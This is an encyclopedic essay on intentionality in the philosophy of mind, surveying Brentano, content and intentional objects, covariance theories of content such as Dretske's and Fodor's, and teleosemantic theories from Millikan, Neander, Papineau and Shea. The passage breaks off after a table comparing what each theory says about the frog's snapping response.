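# Intentionality: Is Mental Content Real or a Way of Describing Minds?

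## What it is for a mental state to be about something

Intentionality is the philosophers' word for aboutness. Someone who sees a tomato has an experience of the tomato. Someone who believes that it is raining has a belief about the weather, and someone who looks for a unicorn is looking for something, even though there are no unicorns. Regrets are about past events. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of a wish that a mosquito would buzz off, which is about the mosquito. A puddle, by contrast, doesn't seem to be about anything, not even the rain that may have made it.

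Philosophers disagree over what aboutness consists in, and some doubt that minds have it at all. People might only read it into one another when they explain behaviour in everyday terms. The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin *tendere* and is based on an image of the mind as a bow that can aim at different targets. Medieval logicians used the related noun *intentio* to mean roughly what we call a concept. The modern debate starts with Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874).

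### Brentano's thesis

Brentano wanted psychology to be a science in its own right, so he needed a criterion to separate its subject matter from that of physics. He found it in directedness. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love or desire, we love or desire something. He wrote, "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* separates three claims in the passage: that mental states aim at things other than themselves, that the things they aim at have "intentional inexistence", and that all mental states and only mental states have intentionality. When people now speak of Brentano's thesis, they usually mean the last claim, that intentionality is the mark of the mental.

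Many readers have misunderstood the word "inexistence". It means that the object exists *in* the mental act, literally inside it. Tim Crane insists in *Brentano on intentionality* that the word has nothing to do with failing to exist. The idea sounds odd today because we start from a world of tables and cities and ask how thoughts can be about them. Brentano started from appearances, which he took to be all that any science can study, and for him the object of an act of hearing was a sound as it appears. On this view, when someone thinks of Paris, the immediate object of the thought is an item in the mind. Segal objects in *Intentionality* that this leaves open what connects that item with the actual city. Brentano himself had dropped this view by 1911.

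Brentano's claim that intentionality is the mark of the mental has outlasted the rest of his theory, but it isn't obviously true. Itches and pains are mental, yet some philosophers think a throbbing pain is about nothing, and that searching for its object is special pleading. Jeff Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, thinks this conclusion is too quick. People feel pains in particular places, so a pain might be about the part of the body where it seems to be. Seeing also has a distinctive feel, and nobody concludes from this that it has no object. Free-floating anxiety, which isn't attached to any particular worry, seems harder to explain this way.

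### Content, vehicle and intentional object

A thought's content is distinct from its object. Brentano treated them as one thing in 1874, but that would make some true denials false. Someone who judges that the aether doesn't exist is correct. If they were rejecting the content of their thought, an item in their own mind, they would be wrong, because that item does exist. Brentano's student Kazimierz Twardowski distinguished content from object in 1894. In his example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski*, a thought of Mozart's birthplace and a thought of the Roman town Juvavum have different contents but the same object, Salzburg.

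Suppose Anna believes that Mozart's birthplace has a castle. The *intentional object* of her belief is Salzburg, the thing she is thinking about. Its *content* is what the belief presents as being so, which we can give by stating when it would be true, namely if the town where Mozart was born has a castle. The *vehicle* is whatever physical state carries that content, perhaps a pattern of firing in Anna's neurons. If she also comes to believe that Juvavum (the Roman name for Salzburg) has a castle, this second belief has the same object but a different content, and she may not realise that both beliefs are about one town. A vehicle need not have the features it represents, and quite a different pattern in someone else's head might carry the same content.

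Frances Egan adds in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that a representation causes things through its vehicle, a point that much of the later argument depends on. In her example of a device that adds, two physical states together cause a third. One mapping treats these states as numerals, and a further mapping assigns the numerals to the numbers 2, 3 and 5. Only the physical states have a causal role in this process, even though the third one stands for the number 5.

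It is hard to say what sort of thing an intentional object is. Crane (2001), in *Intentional objects*, starts from John Searle's answer that intentional objects are ordinary things, such as the actual President Carter whom Bill admires. But people also think about things that don't exist, so Searle's answer implies that some ordinary existing things don't exist. One way to avoid this contradiction is to allow that there *are* non-existent objects, an idea that goes back to Alexius Meinong, another of Brentano's students. Crane finds such objects very hard to make sense of. As Elizabeth Anscombe observed, a man someone thinks about may have no definite height, whereas a man someone hits has one. It is therefore unclear what a non-existent man would be like, or what colour his hair would be.

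Crane proposes that "object" is used here as in "object of attention", not as in "physical object". We can replace "object" with "thing" in "physical object", but "thing of attention" is nonsense. An intentional object is just whatever a subject is thinking of, wanting or looking at, and all such objects have nothing else in common. This removes the misguided question of what kind of thing intentional objects are. It doesn't explain how a thought can have an object that doesn't exist, and Crane acknowledges that he hasn't begun a full account.

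### Three things that make aboutness puzzling

Someone can hunt for a unicorn even if there are none, but a cup can't be next to a plate unless there is a plate, and a burst pipe can't have caused a flood unless there was a burst pipe. Brentano observed in 1911 that if one house is larger than another, the other house must exist too, whereas if someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. He concluded that thinking of something might be merely "quasi-relational". In *Perceiving*, the 1957 book that brought Brentano's problem to many English-speaking philosophers, Roderick Chisholm points out that Diogenes can't sit in his tub unless there is a tub but can look for an honest man whether or not there are any. Crane argues that if relations require both their terms to exist, and we can represent what doesn't exist, then representing isn't a relation. Since causation is a relation,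 Crane concludes that representing in general can't consist in causation. A defender of causal theories might appeal to what Pegasus *would* cause if he existed. Crane replies that this explains a thought about an object that doesn't exist by a causal relation that doesn't exist either.

Mental states can also be wrong. A belief that it is raining can be false, and an experience can present a grey wall as white. Relations such as being next to something or causing something can't be wrong in this way. A cup is either beside a plate or not, and it can't be beside the plate incorrectly. Likewise, if a sprinkler and not the rain wetted the pavement, the rain didn't cause the wetness. A mistake arises only when someone looks out of the window and concludes that it has rained.

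Any theory of content must therefore leave room for misrepresentation, where a state has a content that doesn't fit the facts. This is harder than it looks, as Chisholm argued against a proposal by Rudolf Carnap. Carnap defined the meaning of a word for a speaker as the general condition a thing must meet for that speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose Karl, a German speaker, takes a fox for a dog and is willing to call it *Hund*. The fox then satisfies the meaning of Karl's word under this definition, which implies that Karl has made no mistake. We could instead count only the condition that things meet more often than not when Karl applies a word. But if this is the only fox he ever encounters, the revised definition implies that it doesn't satisfy his word for foxes, which is also false. The obvious repair is to include what Karl believes the animal to be, but the theory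 of meaning was supposed to help explain belief.

Egan lists the possibility of misrepresentation among the widely accepted constraints on a theory of content, and links it to another, that the theory must yield determinate contents. A state can misrepresent only if something determines which conditions would make it accurate.

The third oddity shows up when we report what people think. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent. Yet "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is false, at least as most people hear it, because she takes Clark for an ordinary reporter. In the standard example, someone who doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. Ordinary relations don't depend on which name we use. If Lois is standing next to Clark Kent, she is standing next to Superman,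 and if Clark Kent caused the dent in the car, Superman caused it. In 1892, Gottlob Frege explained the difference by proposing that a name has a *sense*, a way of presenting its bearer, as well as a bearer, and that the truth of a belief report depends on the senses of the names in it.

### Intensionality, and intending to do things

Sentences that behave like the one about Lois are *intensional*, with an s. A sentence is intensional at some position if replacing the term there with another term for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Intensionality is a property of language, while intentionality is a property of the mental states we use such language to describe.

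Chisholm hoped to identify intentional mental states by the logic of the sentences that describe them. He gave three marks of an "intentional" sentence: neither it nor its denial implies that the thing named exists, neither implies that an embedded clause such as "there are tigers in India" is true or false, and terms for the same thing can't always replace each other without changing whether the sentence is true. He argued that to describe believing and hoping, we need either such sentences or special terms that we don't need for anything non-psychological. He presented this as a version of Brentano's thesis. Crane considers it a misreading that persisted for a long time, since Brentano was classifying phenomena and wasn't talking about verbs.

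As a test it also fails in both directions. The novelist Romain Gary also wrote under the name Ajar. Anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, whether they knew it or not, so reports of plain seeing allow the swap, though seeing surely has an object. In the other direction, Speaks uses "cordate" (having a heart) and "renate" (having kidneys), which are true of exactly the same animals. Mammals run a greater risk of heart failure than flatworms because they are cordates, but it is false that they do so because they are renates. The first claim is intensional even though it doesn't mention a mental state. The claim about Superman and the dented car therefore needs some care. When "caused by" links particular people and events, it doesn't matter which names we use for them, but the truth of a "because" claim can depend on which property we mention.

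Intentionality is broader than intending to do something. An intention to finish a letter has intentionality because it is about finishing the letter, and beliefs and fears have it in the same way.

### Original and derived intentionality

Brentano's claim that *only* mental states are about things looks false. A road sign showing a leaping deer is about deer, but it is a sheet of painted metal, not a mental state. Words, maps and portraits pose the same problem.

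The usual answer is that the sign gets its aboutness from people. It warns of deer only because those who put it up and those who drive past treat it as a warning. Chisholm quotes a comparison with the moon, which gets all its light from the sun. A driver's thought that a deer may be ahead doesn't seem to depend on a convention in this way. Philosophers call the sign's intentionality *derived* and the thought's *original*, and the repaired version of Brentano's thesis is that only minds have the original kind.

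The repair requires an explanation of how signs and sentences get their meaning from minds. Paul Grice made the best-known attempt. He held that a speaker means something by intending the audience to form a belief through recognising that intention, and that what a word means in a community depends on what its members mean by it. Critics point out that people also use language to think, when there is no audience. Even so, Speaks reports wide, though far from universal, agreement that some explanation of language in terms of mind will work. Daniel Dennett, among others, rejects the sharp contrast between minds and signs that the explanation starts from, arguing that our own intentionality is itself a product of natural selection.

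### Three questions about content

If thoughts do have original intentionality, we can ask whether it can be explained in other terms. Brentano's followers thought it could not, and W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that this leaves two choices. We can either accept that talk of beliefs and meanings is indispensable and give up the view that the world is wholly physical, or keep that view and treat such talk as baseless. Most philosophers of mind since then have looked for a position that avoids both choices. Jerry Fodor expressed their motive in a line that Speaks quotes: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else."

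Three questions about intentionality are easily confused. One is what determines a mental state's content, such as what makes Anna's belief a belief about Salzburg rather than Vienna. The main candidates are the causes of such states, the biological functions of the systems that use them, and their place in a model of the world that the brain maintains.

A separate question is whether we need to mention content to explain what a brain achieves, since vehicles do the causing. Egan thinks that, strictly, computational neuroscience doesn't need to. On her view, an account of the mechanism and its normal environment is enough, and content is a helpful gloss on that account. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) argues against Egan that content is a genuine explanatory posit in some parts of the field.

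The remaining question is whether content exists *independently of describers*. Answers to it don't follow automatically from answers to the other two. One could hold that contents are perfectly objective and yet idle, or that they depend on our interests and yet that nobody could get through a day of dealing with other people without ascribing them. On independence itself there are five main positions:

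- Realists hold that states have content whatever anyone's interests in describing them.
- Interpretivists hold that people do have contentful states, but that having them consists in being open to the right kind of interpretation, with no further fact behind it.
- Fictionalists hold that talk of content is useful and not literally true.
- Deflationists hold that the vehicles are real and that ascribing content to them is a gloss, justified partly by the describer's purposes.
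- Eliminativists hold that mental states, or some large class of them, have no content.

The borders between these positions are not firm. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, counts fictionalism as a form of eliminativism, which is reasonable if the issue is what exists but less so if it is how scientists ought to talk. Dennett is also difficult to place. He recommends treating a person or an animal as having beliefs because doing so predicts its behaviour. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he means that such talk describes nothing real. He would then need to explain why the predictions come out right, which many physicalists have found awkward to do.

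## Covariance theories: content as reliable correlation

Smoke on a hillside means fire, and twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. The rings would be evidence of the tree's age even if nobody ever counted them, whereas the meaning of a road sign depends on an agreement. Natural meaning of this kind is attractive to content realists because, if some brain states depend on horses or rain in the way the rings depend on the tree's age, those states could be about horses or rain whether or not anyone interprets them.

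Grice called this kind of meaning *natural*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with measles. If Colleen's spots mean that she has measles, then she has measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" has the same message but can be false. Thoughts can also be false, which makes them hard to explain as natural signs.

A causal account also seems to do better than the older idea that a mental state is about whatever it resembles. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper helped to start the current debate, considered a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph resembles both twins equally, but it is of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera.

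### Dretske's definition of information

Fred Dretske worked the idea out in detail in a book of 1981. In his own summary, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he defines information in terms of probability. In symbols:

A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if Pr(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and Pr(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

*k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes the probability of petrol 1, and it wasn't 1 already. Background knowledge can change what someone learns from a signal. For a chess player, the discovery that her opponent's knight isn't on one square carries the information that it is on another only if she already knows it must be on one of the two.

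These probabilities reflect lawful connections between the signal and its source, not anyone's degrees of confidence. A thermometer in Anna's room carries information about her room and not about her neighbour's, even if both rooms are at 22 degrees, because a change next door wouldn't move the mercury.

Dretske had several reasons for insisting on a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is brown (0.91) and that it is male (0.91) without carrying the information that it is a brown male, since the probability of both may be below 0.9. Dretske's xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, could also fail, because it can break down when each link has a probability of only 0.91. A lower threshold would also break the connection between information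 and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know, without looking, that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, Suppes objected that almost nothing real meets this standard. Every Geiger counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when there are none, yet physicists learn a great deal from the counters. He also thought it obvious that information decays as people copy it, and saw no reason for a theory to rule this out.

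Dretske replies that we always measure a correlation against conditions that we treat as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could go soft, but when we say what the needle indicates, we give that possibility a probability of 0. He concedes that there is something "arbitrary or pragmatic" about what we may treat as fixed. This may be a bigger concession than he thought, because it lets our interests help to settle what a signal carries information about, and he had wanted information to be largely independent of interpreters.

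The definition implies that information can't be false. A signal carries the information that a horse is present only if the probability of a horse, given the signal, is 1. A signal that sometimes occurs without a horse therefore doesn't carry that information. Dretske is happy with this result. He says false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so the content of a belief can't simply be the information it carries.

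### The disjunction problem

Suppose Maria has a type of brain state, HORSE, that horses regularly cause and that we take to mean *horse*. One dark night she looks at a cow, HORSE occurs, and she thinks there is a horse in the field. We would say she has made a mistake.

On the simplest covariance theory, a state means whatever regularly causes it. Cows on dark nights regularly cause HORSE too, because they look like horses, so HORSE means *horse or cow on a dark night*. The animal in the field is a cow on a dark night, so Maria's thought is true. Anything else that might mislead her would also be a cause of HORSE and therefore part of its content, so on this theory nobody is ever wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Fodor (1984) gave it its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*.

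The problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that a thought about platypuses can cause a thought about cows. Nobody has misidentified anything, but the simple theory implies that the second thought is about cows or platypus-thoughts, rather than just about cows.

An example helps show what correlation can and can't separate. Suppose Maria comes across 500 horses and 500 cows. She sees 400 of each by day, when HORSE occurs for every horse and no cow. She sees the other 100 of each on dark nights, when she can't tell them apart, and HORSE occurs for 50 of the horses and 50 of the cows. So HORSE occurs 500 times, and 450 of those times she is looking at a horse.

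| Possible content of HORSE | Its probability, given HORSE | Probability of HORSE, given it |
|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| cow on a dark night | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| horse or cow on a dark night | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| horse by day | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When HORSE occurs, *horse or cow on a dark night* is more probable than *horse*. No change in the numbers could reverse this, since a disjunction can't be less probable than one of its parts. Correlation in the other direction can separate the two, because HORSE is more probable given *horse* than given the disjunction, where including the cows lowers the average. But HORSE is even more probable given *horse by day*, and Maria's thought isn't about the time of day. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, calls this the problem of ideal epistemic conditions. A state tends to correlate best with its object in good circumstances for recognising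 it, and those circumstances aren't part of what we think.

### Learning and normal conditions

Dretske's own solution starts from maps. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place because mapmakers use blue to carry that information, and a careless mapmaker can put blue where there is no water. Dretske thinks learning gives brain states a similar function. Adults show a child birds and other animals and correct her until some structure in her head responds to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has been activated by something that isn't a bird. It still means *bird*, because that is the information it developed to carry, so her belief is false.

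Fodor objected that there is no principled line between learning a concept and having learned it, and that a clear line wouldn't help anyway. Suppose all Maria's lessons took place by day, so that only horses caused HORSE. If someone had shown her a cow on a dark night during that period, the cow would have caused HORSE too. Her training therefore fits *horse or cow on a dark night* just as well as it fits *horse*. The theory can't appeal to her teacher's intention that she learn *horse*, because that intention also has content, and the theory was supposed to explain content without assuming any.

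Dretske does have a test for a related case. Everything a child learns to call water contains oxygen, but he says her state doesn't mean *oxygen* because she doesn't respond in the same way to rust or air, which also contain it. This test counts against him in Maria's case, because she does respond to cows on dark nights.

Stampe suggested that only what causes a state in normal conditions counts towards its content. A tree may not grow a ring in a very bad year, so twelve rings mean twelve years only if the weather has been normal. Darkness would presumably count as abnormal for Maria, which would exclude the cows. Cummins (1989) reports in *Covariance II* that Fodor briefly favoured a similar appeal to ideal conditions.

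It is hard to say which conditions are the right ones. As Ryder notes, people need good light to recognise a tuba but darkness to recognise a star. We therefore have to know what a state means before we can say which conditions suit it, so the conditions can't explain the meaning. Fodor also asked why HORSE must mean the same thing in all conditions. Perhaps it means *horse* by day and *horse or cow* at night. Another problem is that one thought can cause another even in normal conditions. Someone daydreaming about horses may go on to think about cows, though nothing has gone wrong and no cow is in sight.

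### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's later theory doesn't appeal to special conditions. Cows on dark nights cause HORSE only because they look like horses and horses cause HORSE. Horses, on the other hand, don't cause HORSE because cows do. In 1987 Fodor proposed that this one-way dependence gives a state its content. On his theory HORSE means *horse* if:

- it is a law that horses cause HORSE;
- anything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, and not the other way round;
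- the dependence holds now, and isn't just a matter of how it came about.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so before, but salivation isn't a thought about food.

Fodor's theory requires two statements to be true of Maria:

- If horses didn't cause HORSE, cows on dark nights wouldn't cause it either.
- If cows on dark nights didn't cause HORSE, horses still would.

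Boghossian explains the requirement in terms of possible worlds, or ways things could have been. There must be a world in which horses cause HORSE and nothing else does, and this world must be closer to ours than any world in which something else causes HORSE and horses don't. If HORSE meant *horse or cow on a dark night*, neither cause's link to HORSE would depend on the other's.

Cummins doubts that both statements are true on any single reading. His own example is about shrews that look like mice, but the same argument applies to Maria. Suppose horses stopped causing HORSE. If this happened because a horsey look no longer affected her, cows on dark nights would stop causing it too, as Fodor needs. But if it happened because a disease had changed how horses look, the cows would still cause HORSE. Now suppose the cows stopped causing it. If Maria had learned to tell them from horses, horses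 would still cause HORSE, as Fodor needs. If a horsey look no longer affected her, they wouldn't. So to get the right answers, Fodor has to imagine a change in her response to the look when he considers horses, and a change in how the animals look to her when he considers cows. Cummins admits that he has no conclusive argument against doing this, but he finds it hard to believe that anything so contrived could be why a thought is about horses.

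It is also unclear why the dependence should hold. HORSE is a pattern of neural activity, and a surgeon with a microelectrode could presumably produce it even if horses had no effect on Maria, so HORSE fails Fodor's condition. Fodor could reply that his conditions are only sufficient for content and that states that fail them may get their content in some other way. But if electrodes or blows to the head can produce any of our mental states, as Ryder observes, the theory may apply to none of them. We could try to exclude the electrode by saying that cows, unlike electrodes, cause HORSE because Maria *mistakes them for horses*, but this relies on what HORSE means, which Fodor wanted the dependence to explain.

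### The best-correlated cause

Other philosophers have returned to probabilities but dropped the requirement of a probability of 1. Robert Rupert's 1999 theory covers simple mental terms for natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. Such a term refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it, which needn't be the kind that causes it most often. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a term occurs on four of the six occasions when someone meets one kind of thing, and on all three occasions when they meet another. The term refers to the second kind because that kind causes it at a higher rate.

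For Maria, the rate is 0.90 for horses and 0.10 for cows, so HORSE refers to horses. The theory excludes *horse by day* and *horse or cow on a dark night* because they don't name natural kinds. This is the right result, but it depends heavily on the restriction to natural kinds, which leaves thoughts about pencils and Tuesdays unexplained. The theory may also go wrong about natural kinds. A child who has seldom seen a pig may think of pigs more reliably when someone asks "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than when she is looking at one. If questions count as a natural kind, the theory implies that her PIG state refers to the question.

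Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith have proposed theories on which a state represents whatever raises its probability by the largest ratio. Bayes's theorem implies that this is always the cause that makes the state most probable, so these theories would select *horse by day* from the candidates in Maria's table.

### The distality problem

Light reflecting off the horse, an image on Maria's retina and activity in the early parts of her visual system all come between a horse and HORSE, and all of them covary with HORSE. Philosophers call the problem of explaining why HORSE nonetheless means the distant object, *horse*, and not *horsey image on the retina*, the distality problem. Dretske's xerox principle doesn't help. A sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing and also that someone is pressing the button. Under the principle, a signal carries information about every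 earlier link in the chain, which gives us no reason to favour one of them.

Suppose a horsey image falls on Maria's retina 500 times, and HORSE occurs each of those times and at no other time. The probability of the image given HORSE is then 1, as is the probability of HORSE given the image. With horses in place of the image, both probabilities are 0.90.

The example isn't unusual. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, prove a general result about chains in which the nearer cause *screens off* the more distant one. In Maria's case this means that once we know whether the image is there, finding out whether there is a horse makes no difference to the probability of HORSE. Write *X* for the presence of a horse, *C* for the image and *B* for the occurrence of HORSE. Then:

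Pr(*B* | *X*) − Pr(*B*) = [Pr(*B* | *C*) − Pr(*B*)] × [Pr(*C* | *X*) − Pr(*C*)] / [1 − Pr(*C*)]

The left-hand side is how much a horse raises the probability of HORSE. It equals how much the image raises that probability, multiplied by a fraction that is less than 1 unless every horse produces the image. Maria's image raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, a rise of 0.5. The fraction is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8, so a horse raises the probability by only 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

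Roche and Sober examine eight theories that use only probabilities and causal relations, along with 240 combinations of them. The result above rules out theories that pick whatever makes the state most probable, including close relatives of Rupert's, Usher's and Eliasmith's. A theory that picks whatever is most probable *given* the state can sometimes favour the horse, because horses produce many different images and each image may be less probable, given HORSE, than a horse is. But on this measure *horse or cow on a dark night* always scores higher than *horse*. None of the theories or combinations can solve both problems. Roche and Sober found one further formula, which squares the probabilities, that can solve both, but it fails once we add the natural assumption that horses and cows on dark nights each make HORSE more likely. They take this as a reason to keep looking, and they don't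 claim that a theory of content has to rely on probabilities alone.

Fodor answers the distality problem by arguing that there are endlessly many ways to detect a cow. A glimpse, a smell or a farmer's remark may be enough, and to someone with the right background knowledge almost anything could be a clue. There is therefore no complete list of the sensory stimulations that cause COW, and Fodor thinks that cows can figure in a law but an open-ended list of stimulations can't. Ryder points out that this works at best for beliefs, since a simple visual state may respond to a fixed set of retinal patterns. Ryder suggests that Fodor could accept that such a state is about those patterns. That would be awkward for perception, since people generally take themselves to see cows and not the state of their own retinas.

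### What reliable correlation provides

Once we choose what to treat as fixed, covariance exists whether or not anyone describes it, and it explains how people can learn about the world from gauges, footprints and tree rings. A signal can also carry the information that something is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic, even if all the balls in the room happen to be plastic. Dretske saw a trace of intentionality in this, since a belief that something is spherical isn't a belief that it is plastic either.

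Covariance cannot tell apart two things that go together by law or by necessity. Every equilateral triangle is equiangular, and Superman is never in the room without Clark Kent, so no signal can carry information about one without the other. To distinguish Lois's beliefs about Superman from her beliefs about Clark Kent, philosophers usually add that her two ways of thinking of him play different roles in her reasoning, but those roles are not a matter of covariance with the world.

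Thoughts about things that don't exist are also hard to explain. Fodor can say that a law connects unicorns with the concept UNICORN even though none exist. But laws connect properties, so such a law doesn't help explain a thought about one particular thing, such as the non-existent planet Vulcan. People may instead build the thought of a unicorn out of thoughts of horses and horns, which have causes of the right kind. We would then have to analyze every such concept into simpler ones, and philosophers have rarely managed to do this.

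Some philosophers conclude that covariance is never content, while others try to supply what it lacks by appealing to function. The height of a column of mercury depends on air pressure as well as temperature, and people can use the same glass tube to measure either. If they use it as a thermometer, its function is to indicate temperature, so its readings are wrong if it leaks. Brain states have no users of this kind, but natural selection might give them functions instead. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier (2018) defends a theory on which a state represents whatever it has the function of covarying with.

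## Teleosemantics: content as biological function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because pumping helped animals survive and have offspring. The noise didn't help them, so it isn't a function of the heart, even though doctors find it useful. A heart that can't pump is therefore malfunctioning in a way that an unusually quiet heart isn't.

Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content by functions of this kind. Functions, unlike correlations, allow for failure. If Maria's HORSE state is for responding to horses, it can still mean *horse* even when a cow seen on a dark night causes it.

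### Functions as selected effects

Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that Z is the function of X if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. This definition counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through him, but conducting current is not the function of his grip. Wright's definition also makes malfunction hard to understand, because a heart that can't pump doesn't result in pumping.

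Most teleosemanticists appeal to selection instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes Karen Neander's 1991 definition of function. Roughly, the function of an organism's part is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Philosophers call this a selected-effect function.

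On this definition, a part can have a function that it can't perform. If disease stops Joe's pineal gland from secreting melatonin, secreting melatonin is still its function. A part may also perform its function very rarely. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that fertilising eggs is the function of sperm, even though nearly all sperm die without doing so.

Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, regardless of anyone's interests in describing them. Content realists therefore hope that biological functions can give brain states equally objective contents. Dennett doubts this because he thinks functions depend on interpretation as much as meanings do.

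Even if functions are objective, we need a rule for deriving content from function. Dretske illustrated the difficulty with ocean bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. This is a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly even when the bacteria die.

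### Millikan: what the consumer needs

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported in 1980 that the monkeys respond to the leopard call by running into trees, to the eagle call by looking up and to the snake call by looking down. Papineau uses these calls to explain Ruth Millikan's distinction between a signal's *producer*, here the monkey that calls, and its *consumers*, the monkeys that respond. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. For example, a monkey's visual system might produce a state that its motor system consumes.

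Millikan's theory gives a procedure for finding out what a signal means:

1. Identify the consumer, and find out what its ancestors achieved by responding to such signals that led selection to preserve consumers of this kind.
2. Look at the past occasions on which they achieved it.
3. Ask what the signal had to correspond to in the world on those occasions for the response to work. This is the signal's content.

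The monkeys' alarm call means *eagle* because looking up in response to it helped ancestral monkeys when an eagle was overhead. It would still mean *eagle* if clouds and aeroplanes caused most of the calls, as Papineau supposes for the sake of argument. An unnecessary glance upwards does a monkey very little harm, but missing an eagle may get it killed, so selection could easily favour a signal that is usually false. Covariance theories have great difficulty with such a signal.

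Millikan's theory assigns contents by a rule for a whole system of signals. A honeybee, for example, dances to show other bees where to find nectar. A change in the dance's direction or length corresponds to a change in the nectar's direction or distance, so a dance that no bee has performed before can still have a content. The rule also helps to exclude background conditions from a signal's content. The bees need oxygen whichever dance they follow, so no particular dance is about oxygen.

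The theory also handles the distality problem well. A frog needs light on its retina to see and catch an insect, but the light doesn't feed it. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that we should take the signal's presence as given and ask what else explains the frog's success. This excludes the light, which helped only by producing the signal.

Some critics object that evolution rewards useful behaviour, not truth. A thirsty monkey may falsely believe that there is water in a stream, set off towards it and find a pool on the way. Papineau answers that the monkey was lucky, because its belief failed to perform its function of fitting the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

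Beliefs that are useful *because* they are false are harder to explain. For example, an inflated view of their own social standing may make people more enterprising. Papineau says such a belief has two functions, to boost confidence and to guide people towards what they want, and that only the second matters for content. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the $100 prize won't win it just because she thinks she is popular. This is plausible, but it means that having a function isn't enough to give a state its content, since we also have to know which of its functions is relevant.

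### Neander: what the producer responds to

Neander starts with the system that produces a representation. Suppose selection favoured a visual system partly because red things cause it to go into a certain state, RED. The system then has the function of responding to red things by going into RED, and RED means *red is present*. Millikan had objected that functions are effects, so we can't learn about a state's causes from a theory of functions. Neander replies that responding to a cause is itself something a system does.

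Light from a tomato also causes RED, so Neander needs a way to exclude the light. She adds that selection favoured the response to the light because it was a means of responding to the tomato's colour, and not the other way round. Critics question whether this addition fits her basic idea. Others object to her requirement that a perceptual state's content be among its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Todd Ganson's argument that people judge distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but have no causal connection with it. Thoughts about tomorrow, which tomorrow does not cause, are not a further objection because Neander's theory is only about perception, but they still need an explanation.

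### Papineau's desires and Shea's task functions

Papineau's earlier theory begins with desires, whose content is the effect that selection favoured them for producing. A belief is true in whatever condition guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires that motivate them. When Anna goes to the fridge because she wants food, the belief she acts on is true if there is food in the fridge. But she also needs beliefs about where the fridge is and whether she can open it, so Papineau has to apply the rule to sets of beliefs and work out each belief's content by comparing different sets.

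Papineau's 2016 version also covers animals without desires. It relies on what he calls a part's *specific* function. The heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen round the body, which keeps the animal alive. Only pumping is specific to the heart, because if the heart pumps and no oxygen arrives, the lungs may have failed. Papineau identifies a signal's content with the condition that ensures the behaviour it prompts will achieve the specific function of the system it belongs to.

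Nicholas Shea's theory doesn't require a separate producer and consumer, which suits brains whose parts are heavily interconnected. It starts from *task functions*. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and if natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised it. Shea also allows for functions that come from a designer. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light just barely counts as doing so robustly, while one that responds only to temperature doesn't. Internal states have content when the system uses them to achieve such outcomes and they either carry information about the world or have relations to each other that mirror relations in the world.

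### Frogs, toads and cardboard worms

A frog shoots out its tongue at almost anything small and dark that moves past it. In a pond this is often a fly, which the frog eats, but the frog will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. Seeing the pellet produces some state in the frog's brain that triggers the snap, and philosophers have argued for decades about what that state represents.

| Theory | Content of the frog's state | Is a healthy frog mistaken about the pellet? |
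|---|---|---|
| Millikan | *frog food there* | Yes |
| Papineau (2016) | *flying insect there* | Yes |
| Neander | *something small, dark and moving there* | No |

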